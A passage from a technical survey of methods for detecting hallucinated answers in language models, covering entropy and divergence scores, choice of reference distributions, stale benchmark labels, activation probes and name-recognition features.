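A Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.10 could mean that 50% of the tokens in wrong answers and 40% of the tokens in right answers have an entropy above some cutoff. If both kinds of token were equally common, the best cutoff would classify 55% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

Statistical significance depends on the number of tokens as well as the size of the distance. Suppose a model gives 500 answers of ten tokens each and gets 27% of them wrong, the median rate in the experiment. With these 5,000 tokens, a distance of about 0.04 is significant at the 5% level. For a single ten-token answer tested against a very large reference, the distance would have to be about 0.41 to be significant at the same level.

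Longer answers are easier to classify because small differences add up. The mean token entropies of right and wrong answers typically differed by 0.19 standard deviations. If tokens were independent and their averages followed a bell curve, the average entropy of an answer would have the following AUROC:

| Tokens in the answer | Expected AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.91 |

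The figure for ten tokens is close to the 0.65 that the researchers observed, and most of their question sets produced answers of about ten tokens. They also simulated longer answers by drawing tokens at random from the two pools. Error rates fell from around 30–40% at ten tokens to below 0.1% at 1,000.

The simulation overstates how well the method would work on real text, because it draws every token of a long wrong answer from the pool for wrong answers. A biography of 1,000 tokens may contain a single invented date, which would barely change the average. The method could score each claim separately, but each claim would again have only a few tokens.

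Earlier studies found the same contrast between groups and individual outputs. Cha and Lee (2024), in *Pre-trained Language Models Return Distinguishable Probability Distributions to Unfaithfully Hallucinated Texts*, had 24 older models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, process texts that were either faithful or unfaithful to a source. The groups differed significantly in 88% to 98% of cases, depending on the type of model and the measure. The average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance ranged from 0.27 to 0.39. Because each text's score was an average over the whole text, these distances imply that the best cutoff would classify about 63% to 70% of texts correctly if the groups were equal in size. Larger models did not reliably separate the groups better, and in the T5 family they separated them much less well.

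Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025), in *Hallucination Detection*, used embeddings instead of entropies. They asked Llama 2 and Llama 3 about 64 events that took place after Llama 2's training data ended, and treated Llama 2's answers as invented and Llama 3's as sound. Each model answered each question 16 times, giving 1,024 answers and 523,776 pairwise distances per model. The two sets of distances differed significantly (p < 0.01), but the best detector was right only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

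This experiment has two further problems. Each answer appears in 1,023 of the half a million distances, so they provide far less evidence than the same number of independent measurements would. Also, all the invented answers came from Llama 2 and all the sound ones from Llama 3, so the detector may have learned to recognize Llama 2's style. If so, it would not help find invented answers from Llama 3.

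### Removing the source

A researcher can check whether an answer depends on a retrieved document by removing it from the prompt and measuring how much the model's predictions change. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, do this one sentence at a time. The model first answers with all the sentences in its prompt. The software then removes one sentence and runs the same answer through the model again, which gives two next-token distributions at each position. The score for sentence c is the sum of the divergences over the answer's tokens:

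score(c) = Σⱼ JS(Pⱼ with c, Pⱼ without c)

In the Titanic example, the model gives the year tokens 1912, 1913 and 1922 probabilities of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) without a passage, and (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) with a sentence that states the correct year. The even mixture of these two distributions is (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). The distribution with the sentence has a KL divergence of 0.168 bits from this mixture, and the one without it has 0.126 bits. The year token contributes the average of these, 0.15 bits, to the score.

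| Sentence in the prompt | With the sentence | Without it | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 1912 | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.15 bits |
| Gives 1922 | (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.35 bits |
| Gives 1912, but the model was already sure | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0 |

The false sentence scores highest because it changes the predictions most. A high score means that the answer depends on the source, which may be wrong. A correct answer can score zero if the model would have given it without the source.

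In a real example, a small model answered "A mosquito has two wings" from a passage that mentioned "a pair of wings". The token "two" had the highest divergence in the answer. The method therefore indicates which words depend on the source, and on which sentence. Li and colleagues tested four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on three question sets, and checked whether the top-scoring sentence was the one the dataset marked as evidence. Average accuracy was about 11% higher than with earlier methods. The method requires one extra run of the model for each sentence in the passage, or about 94 runs for a typical question in the set with the longest passages.

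If every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, Li and colleagues suggest labeling the answer "low-evidence", since the model may have answered from memory or received irrelevant documents. This warning is sensible, but it can be wrong when the source repeats a fact. If two sentences give the year of the sinking, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both may score close to zero.

The scale of the scores is also unclear. In one example, the paper gives a score of 41.86 for the answer "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre." The Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed one bit per token, so a total of 41.86 bits would require at least 42 tokens, but the answer has only 22 characters. The scores must therefore be on some other scale, so a threshold of 0.02 bits does not apply to them directly.

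### Choosing the distance

Li and colleagues compared Jensen–Shannon divergence with KL divergence, total variation, Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy, the last of which requires choosing a measure of similarity between tokens. Jensen–Shannon gave the best trade-off between accuracy and the amount of computation required on all three question sets. They object to KL because it has no upper limit and because its asymmetry can change which sentence ranks first.

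Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy need a measure of how close tokens are to each other, and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens has no natural one. If the measure counts changed letters, "Paris" is closer to "Party" than to "Lyon", even though Paris and Lyon are both French cities. Embeddings avoid this problem, but a token's meaning depends on its context, and the researcher has to choose which embedding to use.

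Their argument against total variation is weaker. They consider a model with probabilities of (0.52, 0.43, 0.05) for three tokens, and two ways in which removing a sentence could move 0.05 of the probability. Moving it from the third token to the second leaves the most probable token unchanged. Moving it from the first to the second changes the most probable token, and so changes the answer under greedy decoding. Total variation is 0.05 in both cases, which they count as a reason to prefer Jensen–Shannon. But Jensen–Shannon does worse on the same numbers:

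| | Third token to second | First token to second |
|---|---|---|
| New distribution | (0.52, 0.48, 0) | (0.47, 0.48, 0.05) |
| Most probable token | Unchanged | Changes |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.026 bits | 0.002 bits |
| KL (before ‖ after) | Infinite | 0.008 bits |

The harmless change has a Jensen–Shannon divergence about 14 times that of the change that alters the answer. If no other token were affected, the 0.02-bit threshold would also label the wrong case "low-evidence". None of these three measures depends on which token is most probable, so a researcher who cares about the most probable token should check it directly.

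The better argument for Jensen–Shannon is that it has an upper limit, so a single token cannot dominate the sum. *Bridging External and Parametric Knowledge* (2025) uses it instead of KL divergence for a similar reason. Its detector compares a model's internal representations of differently worded versions of a question, and KL divergence was high in the middle layers whether or not the model hallucinated.

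### Comparing the response with the prompt

A detector can also measure how far a response departs from the prompt. *Prompt-Response Semantic Divergence Metrics for Faithfulness Hallucination and Misalignment Detection* (Halperin, 2025) defines confabulation as a response wholly or partly unrelated in meaning to the prompt, including any documents in it. This definition is broader than Farquhar and colleagues', which requires an answer to be both wrong and arbitrary.

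The software writes ten paraphrases of the prompt and collects four answers to each. It computes an embedding for every sentence and sorts the sentences from prompts and answers into shared topics. Jensen–Shannon divergence then compares the topics of each paraphrase with those of its answers, and the software averages the ten results. Wasserstein distance compares the embeddings directly. It is easier to justify here than for tokens, because embeddings already have distances between them. The final score divides a weighted sum by the entropy of the prompt's topics:

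score = (0.7 × JS + 0.3 × W) / H(prompt)

Halperin applied this to GPT-4o with three prompts that allowed increasing creative freedom: a factual summary of the Hubble Space Telescope, an interpretation of *Hamlet*, and a fictional ethical dilemma about AI.

| | Hubble | *Hamlet* | Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Wasserstein | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Weighted sum | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
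| Entropy of the prompt's topics | 1.92 | 1.83 | 1.21 |
| Final score | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.59 |

The scores rise as Halperin predicted, but much of the rise comes from the prompts. The weighted sum is 29% higher for the dilemma than for Hubble. After the division, the dilemma's score is twice as high, because its prompt covered a less varied mix of topics. One prompt of each kind is too few to tell whether creative freedom or some other feature of the prompts caused the difference.

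The comparison also ranks tasks rather than separating true answers from false ones. A user who asks for fiction wants new content, so a high score for the dilemma doesn't indicate failure. Halperin fairly criticizes semantic entropy on the same grounds. Semantic entropy was highest for the Hubble summary (2.22, versus 0.85 for *Hamlet*), probably because a long factual answer can vary in content without being wrong.

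Halperin uses KL(answer ‖ prompt) as a second measure, of how much the response adds to the prompt. It was 7.1 for Hubble, 5.1 for *Hamlet* and 19.6 for the dilemma. A value of 19.6 requires some topic to be more than 700,000 times as common in the answers as in the prompt. A prompt of about 150 words has too few sentences to produce such a ratio unless the topic is absent from it. The result therefore depends heavily on the tiny probability that the software gives to absent topics. The same problem arose in the Titanic example, where nobody answered 1922.

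*Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) uses a related method, comparing the embeddings of the question and the answer with a fixed mix of four distances, including Jensen–Shannon. In a later paper, *Semantic Faithfulness and Entropy Production Measures to Tame Your LLM Demons* (2025), Halperin treats the question, the context and the answer as three separate distributions over shared topics, so his method can distinguish an answer that strays from the question from one that strays from the context. But an answer can be close to both and still be false. For example, "The Titanic sank in 1913" has almost the same topic and wording as the correct answer, so a distance based on topics will barely separate them.

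### Unusual, unsupported and off topic

High token entropy means that the model's predictions were unusually uncertain. A small change after removing the source means that the answer may not depend on it, and a large distance from the prompt means that the response covers different ground. Suppose a user supplies a passage and asks when the Titanic sank. The three scores would probably come out as follows:

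| Answer | Token entropy | Change without the passage | Distance from the prompt | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912, which the model already knew | Low | Small | Small | Yes |
| 1913, which the model learned in training | Low | Small | Small | No |
| 1912, which the model took from the passage | Low | Large | Small | Yes |
| 1922, which the model took from a false passage | Low | Large | Small | No |
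| 1912, nearly tied with 1913 | High | Small | Small | Yes |
| "The Hindenburg burned in 1937" | Low | Small | Large | Yes |

The two answers from memory have the same scores, although only one is true, and so do the two answers from the passage. The answer with the highest entropy is correct, and so is the off-topic remark about the Hindenburg.

These scores can still be useful when truth is not the only requirement. A law firm may want every statement in a summary to come from its own case files. It would want the software to flag a date the model supplied from memory, even if the date is right.

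## How the choice of reference changes the score

A detector can rank the same two outputs in opposite orders depending on its reference, even if the measured quantity and the distance measure stay the same. Suppose a translation model translates two three-word sentences, and a researcher records how the model divides its attention among the source words. The shares are (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) for output A and (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for output B. The reference could be uniform, with a third of the attention on each word, or it could be the typical pattern in good translations, say (0.85, 0.10, 0.05).

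| Total variation distance | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| From the uniform reference | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| From typical good translations | 0.51 | 0.05 |

Changing the reference from uniform to the good translations changes which case looks abnormal, from B to A. The same reversal occurs when KL divergence is used as the distance. A and B score 0.00 and 1.02 bits against the uniform reference, but 1.02 and 0.02 bits against the good translations. A researcher who picks the uniform reference assumes that sound translations draw evenly on every source word. Using good translations as the reference replaces this assumption with examples, but someone has to choose them.

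### Two references for the same translations

The clearest test of the choice of reference comes from *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022), which studied an older kind of system, a German–English translation model with only 77 million parameters. For each word it generates, such a model computes attention weights over the source sentence. The researchers averaged these weights over the whole translation to get one distribution over the source words.

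Their first score is the total variation distance between this distribution and a uniform one. It rises when attention piles up on a few tokens, such as a full stop, a pattern that earlier researchers had linked to hallucinations. The second score uses stored translations:

1. The researchers ran the model on held-out text and stored the attention distributions of the 250,000 translations that an automatic quality measure rated highest.
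2. For a new translation, the software selects up to 1,000 stored ones whose length is within 10% of the new one's.
3. It computes the Wasserstein distance to each, so moving attention to a distant word costs more than moving it to a neighboring one.
4. It averages the four smallest distances.

A new translation therefore gets a low score if it resembles a few good translations, even if it is far from the average one.

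Human annotators labelled the 3,415 translations in the test set, marking 118 as fully detached from the source, 90 as strongly detached and 86 as repetitive. In one fully detached case, a German sentence about moving into the rooms and opening the windows became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." The table gives the AUROC of each score and of a combined score that uses the stored translations unless the uniform score is extreme.

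| Kind of hallucination | Uniform reference | Stored good translations | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | 0.964 | 0.882 | 0.966 |
| Strongly detached | 0.722 | 0.776 | 0.789 |
| Repetitive | 0.698 | 0.878 | 0.857 |
| All | 0.804 | 0.842 | 0.872 |

The uniform reference would look better on a test set of only fully detached translations, and the stored translations would look better on one of only repetitive translations. Two other language pairs come close to these cases. Nearly all the Romanian–English hallucinations were fully detached, and the uniform reference did better (0.993 against 0.965). Nearly all the Nepali–English ones were repetitive, and the stored translations did better (0.902 against 0.815), though there were only 30 hallucinations. A third detector, which flags improbable translations, scored 0.92 on Romanian but only 0.26 on Nepali, where the model tended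 to give its repetitive translations a higher probability than its sound ones.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reference, because the two scores also measure distance differently. The score with the uniform reference counts how much attention must move but ignores how far. When Guerreiro and colleagues used this same measure with the stored translations, the overall AUROC for the stored translations fell from 0.842 to 0.818. Their lead over the uniform reference shrank from 3.8 points to 1.4, so more than half of it came from the distance measure. Guerreiro and colleagues ran this check only on all hallucinations together, so it does not show how much of the 18-point gap on repetitive translations is due to the reference.

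They also varied the stored set.

| Stored set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Highest-rated translations of similar length | 0.842 |
| Human translations of similar length | 0.840 |
| The model's translations of any quality, similar length | 0.833 |
| Highest-rated translations, at most 100 per comparison | 0.830 |
| Highest-rated translations of any length | 0.807 |

Matching the length matters most. Without it, the stored translations give almost the same AUROC as the uniform reference. A translation that repeats itself is too long for its source, so its attention pattern is unusual compared with those of normal translations of the same length. The quality filter adds only 0.9 points, partly because hallucinations are rare in ordinary translation, so few would enter the stored set even without the filter. "Translations of similar length" would describe this reference better than "good translations".

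Some severe errors look normal against either reference. For example, when the model copied the German sentence instead of translating it, its attention moved steadily from word to word, as it does in a good translation.

### Inventions that resemble correct answers

Embedding distance can similarly miss false answers that are worded like true ones. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, measured how often this happens. A non-expert answered 212 questions from memory on subjects such as medicine, finance and programming, which imitates provoked confabulation in patients. Marín paired each invented answer with a correct one of similar length. A detector succeeds on a pair if the correct answer's embedding is closer to the question's than the invented answer's is, so guessing would succeed half the time.

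For comparison, Marín had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write plausible false answers to the same questions, and took 500 pairs from HaluEval, a benchmark whose false answers come from ChatGPT. The ranges cover four embedding models.

| False answers | Detected | Similarity to the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 69–78% | 0.72–0.92 |
| Written by Claude | 73–76% | 0.86–0.96 |
| From HaluEval | 88–97% | 0.10–0.78 |

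A detector that does well on HaluEval may do much worse on invented answers that keep the vocabulary and form of a correct one. Marín suggests that the HaluEval answers are easy to spot because a model leaves traces when asked to write something false. The results for Claude count against this explanation, since Claude also wrote false answers on request, and they were about as hard to detect as those a person wrote. The way each dataset pairs its answers seems a more likely cause. For example, Marín removed differences in length that could have given the false answer away.

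Detection also varied with the subject. When asked what the GROUP BY command does in a database, the person described splitting a query across several machines. This is wrong, but it has the form of a correct explanation and uses the same technical terms. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, the person described repairing misfolded proteins, which brought in vocabulary from another part of biology. Detection was 57% in fields where answers follow a fixed template and 88% in fields where answers explain how something works. These rates come from one person's invented answers in one language, so they are better evidence that detection differs between subjects than of how much it differs.

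Closeness to the question had an AUROC of 0.94 on HaluEval but did worse than chance, at 0.37, on TruthfulQA, which pairs true answers with common misconceptions. The misconceptions were usually closer to the question than the true answers were. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on TruthfulQA to 0.63, but a researcher would need the labels to know to reverse it.

Marín also tried a reference built from correct answers, using the average direction from a question's embedding to the embedding of its answer. On TruthfulQA, this reference had an AUROC of 0.579 when it included the true answers under test. Holding those answers out removed more than half of the small apparent signal and lowered the AUROC to 0.535, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

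### Whether rankings hold across tasks

If results depend this much on the kind of error, the best detector for one task may do poorly on another. *OpenHalDet* tests this with 16 detectors, 17 datasets and four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. All detectors score the same responses, which GPT-4o-mini labels as correct or hallucinated. The table shows AUROC for four detectors on responses from Llama 3.1 8B.

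| Detector | What it measures | Questions | Summaries | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How improbable the tokens are | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Semantic entropy | Disagreement in meaning between samples | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| EigenScore | Spread of activations between samples | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| SAPLMA | A trained classifier's reading of activations | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

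EigenScore ranks first of all the detectors on code and last on summaries. Its lead on code is under one point and could easily be chance, because the test sets are small. The benchmark reserves a fifth of each dataset for testing, which is only about 33 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, one of the two code datasets. The drop from 0.72 on code to 0.51 on summaries is less likely to be chance.

With this model, semantic entropy did worse than perplexity on seven of the benchmark's eight task types, and its AUROC on questions was well below the 0.79 in the 2024 experiments. However, the settings differ in that *OpenHalDet* draws five samples instead of ten, which gives a coarser estimate of disagreement, and some of its questions are multiple-choice.

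Changing the model can also reorder the detectors. A classifier that predicts semantic entropy from activations ranked third on questions with Llama 3.1 8B (0.81) but twelfth with Llama 3.2 3B (0.66). On tool use, though, SAPLMA and another trained classifier, MIND, were the top two detectors with all four models, scoring 0.86 or higher.

The trained classifiers have an advantage in this comparison. The benchmark trains them on 60% of each dataset and tests them on another part of it, so their reference always comes from the task being tested. A chatbot's users ask too many kinds of questions for its developer to label examples of each.

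### References from another domain

Pooling several subjects can weaken a score that works well within each. Suppose right answers score 10 and wrong answers 11 on multiplication, while right answers score 20 and wrong answers 21 on history. The AUROC is 1 within each subject, but it falls to 0.75 when they are pooled, because wrong multiplication answers score lower than right history answers.

*What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit et al., 2025) measured how widely the activations of Llama 3.1 8B spread as it read right and wrong numerical answers to questions about multiplication, historical dates and word counts. For the largest errors, this spread distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on dates and 0.53 on counts. Across all three subjects together, the AUROC was 0.57, because the spread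 differed far more between subjects than between right and wrong answers.

The remedy is to keep the same measurement but change the reference. The software makes six copies of each answer, adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number, and measures how many standard deviations the original lies from the average of the copies. A correct answer should stand out from its altered copies, but a wrong answer should not, because it is one wrong number among others. For the smallest errors, this change raised the AUROC on the pooled questions from 0.56 to 0.96.

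This is strong evidence that the reference caused most of the failure. It is less certain that the method would work as a practical detector. The researchers wrote the answers themselves instead of letting the model generate them, and they reported the best result from any of the model's 32 layers. The method also needs a list of small alterations, which is easy to make for a number but hard for a dissertation title.

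Another way to avoid differences between subjects is to use other answers to the same question as the reference. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) drew 150 answers to each of 200 questions from ten base models. They kept questions that a model sometimes answered correctly, and found that correct answers generally lay closer together than invented ones. With labels for 30 to 50 answers to a question, their method classified the remaining answers with an F1 score above 0.9. (F1 combines the share of invented answers that are flagged with the share of flagged answers that are invented, and 1 is perfect.) However, anyone who can label 30 answers to a question already knows the correct one. The method can reduce the labelling needed to build a dataset, but it would not help a user who has asked something new.

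Detectors that learn their reference from labelled activations also transfer poorly. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, computed the direction in which a model's average activation moves between factual and hallucinated answers. Directions from different datasets had a cosine similarity of about 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The source of the answers also mattered. In a small test on TruthfulQA, a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.943 on answers that came with the dataset, but the direction from those answers scored 0.477, no better than guessing, on text the model generated itself.

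*When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) trained detectors on general knowledge and tested them on biomedical questions. Detectors that used only the answer's activations performed much worse on the biomedical questions. Another method first removes what the answer's representation has in common with the question's representation. It beat the best of these detectors by more than 10 AUROC points on all four models. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found a similar failure in detectors that use a small set of neurons, and concluded that each new domain needs its own labels.

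A threshold can fail to transfer even when the score still ranks answers well. *HalluScan* (2026) set thresholds on one domain and applied them to others. Models hallucinated on 93% of its scientific questions and 2.5% of its common-sense ones. Thresholds from domains with many hallucinations had F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.85 on other such domains and 0.06 on common sense. Much of this gap comes from the difference in hallucination rates. A program that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.96 on the scientific questions and 0.05 on the common-sense ones, so an F1 score means little without the hallucination rate.

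### References that go stale

A reference can also go out of date. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, still lists China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" doesn't match the reference. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) selected time-sensitive questions from five popular benchmarks and searched the web for current answers. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the benchmarks' answers to these questions no longer matched the current ones.

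The upper figure is hard to believe. It comes from BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, so nearly two thirds of the answers would have had to flip since 2019. The researchers' search tool was right in about 90% of the cases they checked by hand, and its mistakes would also count as outdated answers. The figures for the other four benchmarks, 24% to 37%, are more plausible.

When reference answers are outdated, models lose points for giving current ones. This happened to GPT-4o-mini on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, and to the older Llama 2 7B on 9% to 15%. An outdated passage in the prompt can also lead a model to give the outdated answer. Without BoolQ's passages, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched current facts more often than they matched the benchmark's answers, by 2.7 percentage points. With the passages, they matched the benchmark's answers more often, by 12.2 points.

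Stale labels also distort detectors' scores, and researchers often test detectors on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, two of the five benchmarks. Suppose a detector's true AUROC is 0.90, but a fifth of the answers labelled as errors are in fact up to date and score like other correct answers. The measured AUROC would be 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50, or 0.82, because true answers that the detector correctly passed would be counted as missed inventions.

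Model updates can also make a reference obsolete. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that a provider's update can change an application's behavior even when its code stays the same. According to *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), simple classifiers on activations need retraining whenever the model changes. Retraining does not always restore their accuracy. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) trained new classifiers after light fine-tuning of several models and found that classifier performance improved on the TriviaQA dataset but declined on NQ-Open.

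Changing the prompt can lower a classifier's score as much as changing the model. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), shortening the prompt lowered the AUROC of standard classifiers by an average of 11.1 points over six sets of trivia questions. A second type of classifier describes each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of examples, which allows it to work on other models. It lost 8.1 points when the prompt was shortened, about twice the 4.1 points it lost when the model was changed.

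Developers can check regularly whether a reference still fits, but frequent checks create false alarms. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that a daily test at the 5% significance level will almost certainly raise a false alarm within a year even if nothing changes. The expected number is about 18 a year. The paper proposes a test that limits the chance of any false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts, and works without an initial period of normal data.

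### References that include the model's own errors

Labels are expensive, so a developer may build the reference from all of a model's past outputs and accept that some are wrong. The harm depends on how many errors enter the reference and how different they are. If a share γ of the pooled tokens comes from wrong answers, the largest gap between the pooled cumulative distribution and the clean one is

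gap = γ × (gap between wrong and right answers)

In the entropy test by Villani and colleagues, the median values give a gap of only about 0.03 (27% of 0.10), which helps explain why adding wrong answers hardly affected their results. The gap was small because the entropies of right and wrong answers barely differed. A mixed reference would do more harm to a measurement that separated them better, so this result does not justify ignoring errors in general.

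In some experiments, models answered 78% of the questions incorrectly. A reference pooled from those answers would consist mostly of errors, so a detector that flags unusual answers could flag the correct ones.

A reference taken from the start of a long conversation can have the same problem. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested monitors that learn what is normal from an early stretch of data, then watch for a decline. When the model kept the full conversation history, its performance fell from the first turn, so the "normal" stretch already included the decline. In one test with false alarms limited to 5%, the best monitor raised an alarm after only 6.7% of real changes. One monitor needed 40 turns before it could raise an alarm, but the first planned change came at turn 34.

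### What to report with a score

A reader can't interpret a distance from a reference without knowing how the researcher built the reference and tested the score. A report should state:

- **The reference:** which outputs it contains and how many, the model version, prompt and date behind them, and who or what judged them to be sound.
- **Matching:** whether the software compares a new output with the whole reference or only with similar items, such as texts of the same length.
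- **The measurement:** the quantity, the distance and, for Wasserstein distance, the cost of moving probability.
- **Overlap:** whether any test answers also helped to build the reference or choose the settings.
- **The threshold:** how the researcher set it, and how common inventions were in that data and in the test data.
- **The errors:** what kinds the test set contains, with a separate result for each.
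- **The labels:** where they come from and when someone last checked them.
- **A second reference:** the result when the quantity and the distance stay the same and only the reference changes.

Scoring against a second reference can take little computing time. Guerreiro and colleagues used ordinary processors to score all 3,415 translations, which took less than half a second against the uniform reference and just over four minutes against the stored translations.

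## Signals inside the model when it invents an answer

The wording of an invented answer may not show that it was invented, so researchers also look for signs in the model's activations. In tests by Kim and colleagues, activations identified confabulations best, while wording identified expressed uncertainty best. Companies rarely give outsiders access to the activations of commercial models, so most of this research uses open models.

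### Reading an activation and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number in an activation h by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, 2 and −1. With weights of 1 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.5, the total is 1 and the probability is 0.73. Researchers fit a probe's weights to examples labelled as sound or invented. The best layer depends on the model. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes worked best on layers 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but on layers 19 to 25 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B.

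An accurate probe establishes only a correlation. A thermometer detects a fever, but warming the thermometer does not make the patient ill. To test whether a signal affects the answer, researchers have to change it and see what happens. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction d to the activation:

h′ = h + α d

Patching replaces the activation with one from another run. Both methods need a control, such as a random direction of the same length, because any large enough disturbance will change the output.

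### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signals that a model recognizes a name. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features respond to a recognizable concept.

The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They left out the names in between and scored each feature:

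score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature that responds to 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85, the difference between the two rates. To find features that work for every kind of name, the researchers ranked them by their lowest score among the four kinds. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. One responded to real names, Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another responded to made-up ones, "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

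Steering showed that these features affect behavior. When the researchers added the unknown-name feature, the smaller chat model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing the same direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent an answer. With that feature added, the model made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it normally declined to answer questions about.

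The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Some parts of the attention step copy facts about a name to the position where the answer begins, and they give less weight to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced this weight even for known names.

The steering vector was about twice as long as a typical activation, so it pushed the model well outside its normal range. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

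A model can recognize a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. Ferrando and colleagues looked only at questions that an earlier Gemma chat model had tried to answer, and found that the best feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. That feature also responded to ordinary text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

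### A default refusal that familiar names suppress

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, has a similar mechanism. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, it continues with "Pickleball". If a user asks the same question in a chat, it apologizes and names no sport. The refusal depends on several groups of features:

1. The chat format activates "can't answer" features, which push the model toward an apology. They are active by default.
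2. An unfamiliar name activates further features that strengthen this push.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features.
4. With the apology suppressed, features related to Jordan and to sports lead to "Basketball".

Strengthening the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin makes the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

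The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. The model declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

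| Question | Familiar name? | Needed fact available? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | Yes | Yes | Correct answer |
| Michael Batkin's sport | No | No | Refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson | No | No | Refusal |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Yes | No | Invention |

On this account, the model invents an answer when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model lacks the fact. The evidence comes from a few prompts, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The circuit is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

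### Flagging invented names as the model writes

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to check each name, date or citation while a model writes a long answer. The probes use activations that the model has already computed, whereas semantic entropy requires generating several extra answers.

The researchers collected long answers from five open models about famous people, court cases, scientific topics and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name, date or citation in the answers and labelled it as supported or not. They then trained the probe to predict these labels from activations near the last layer. The probe gives each token a probability of being unsupported, and an item's score is the highest probability among its tokens, because the error may lie in a single token, such as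 the last two digits in "born in 2002".

A second version also trains small additions to the model's own weights, known as LoRA adapters. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Detector | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Next-token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
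| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes had the advantage of training on about 25,000 labelled answers, while semantic entropy uses no labels. But they also did well on the medical and mathematical test sets, which the researchers had kept out of training. The probes' lead was less consistent for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. On trivia, next-token entropy scored 0.94 and the simple probe 0.92, and on mathematics semantic entropy and the simple probe were nearly equal.

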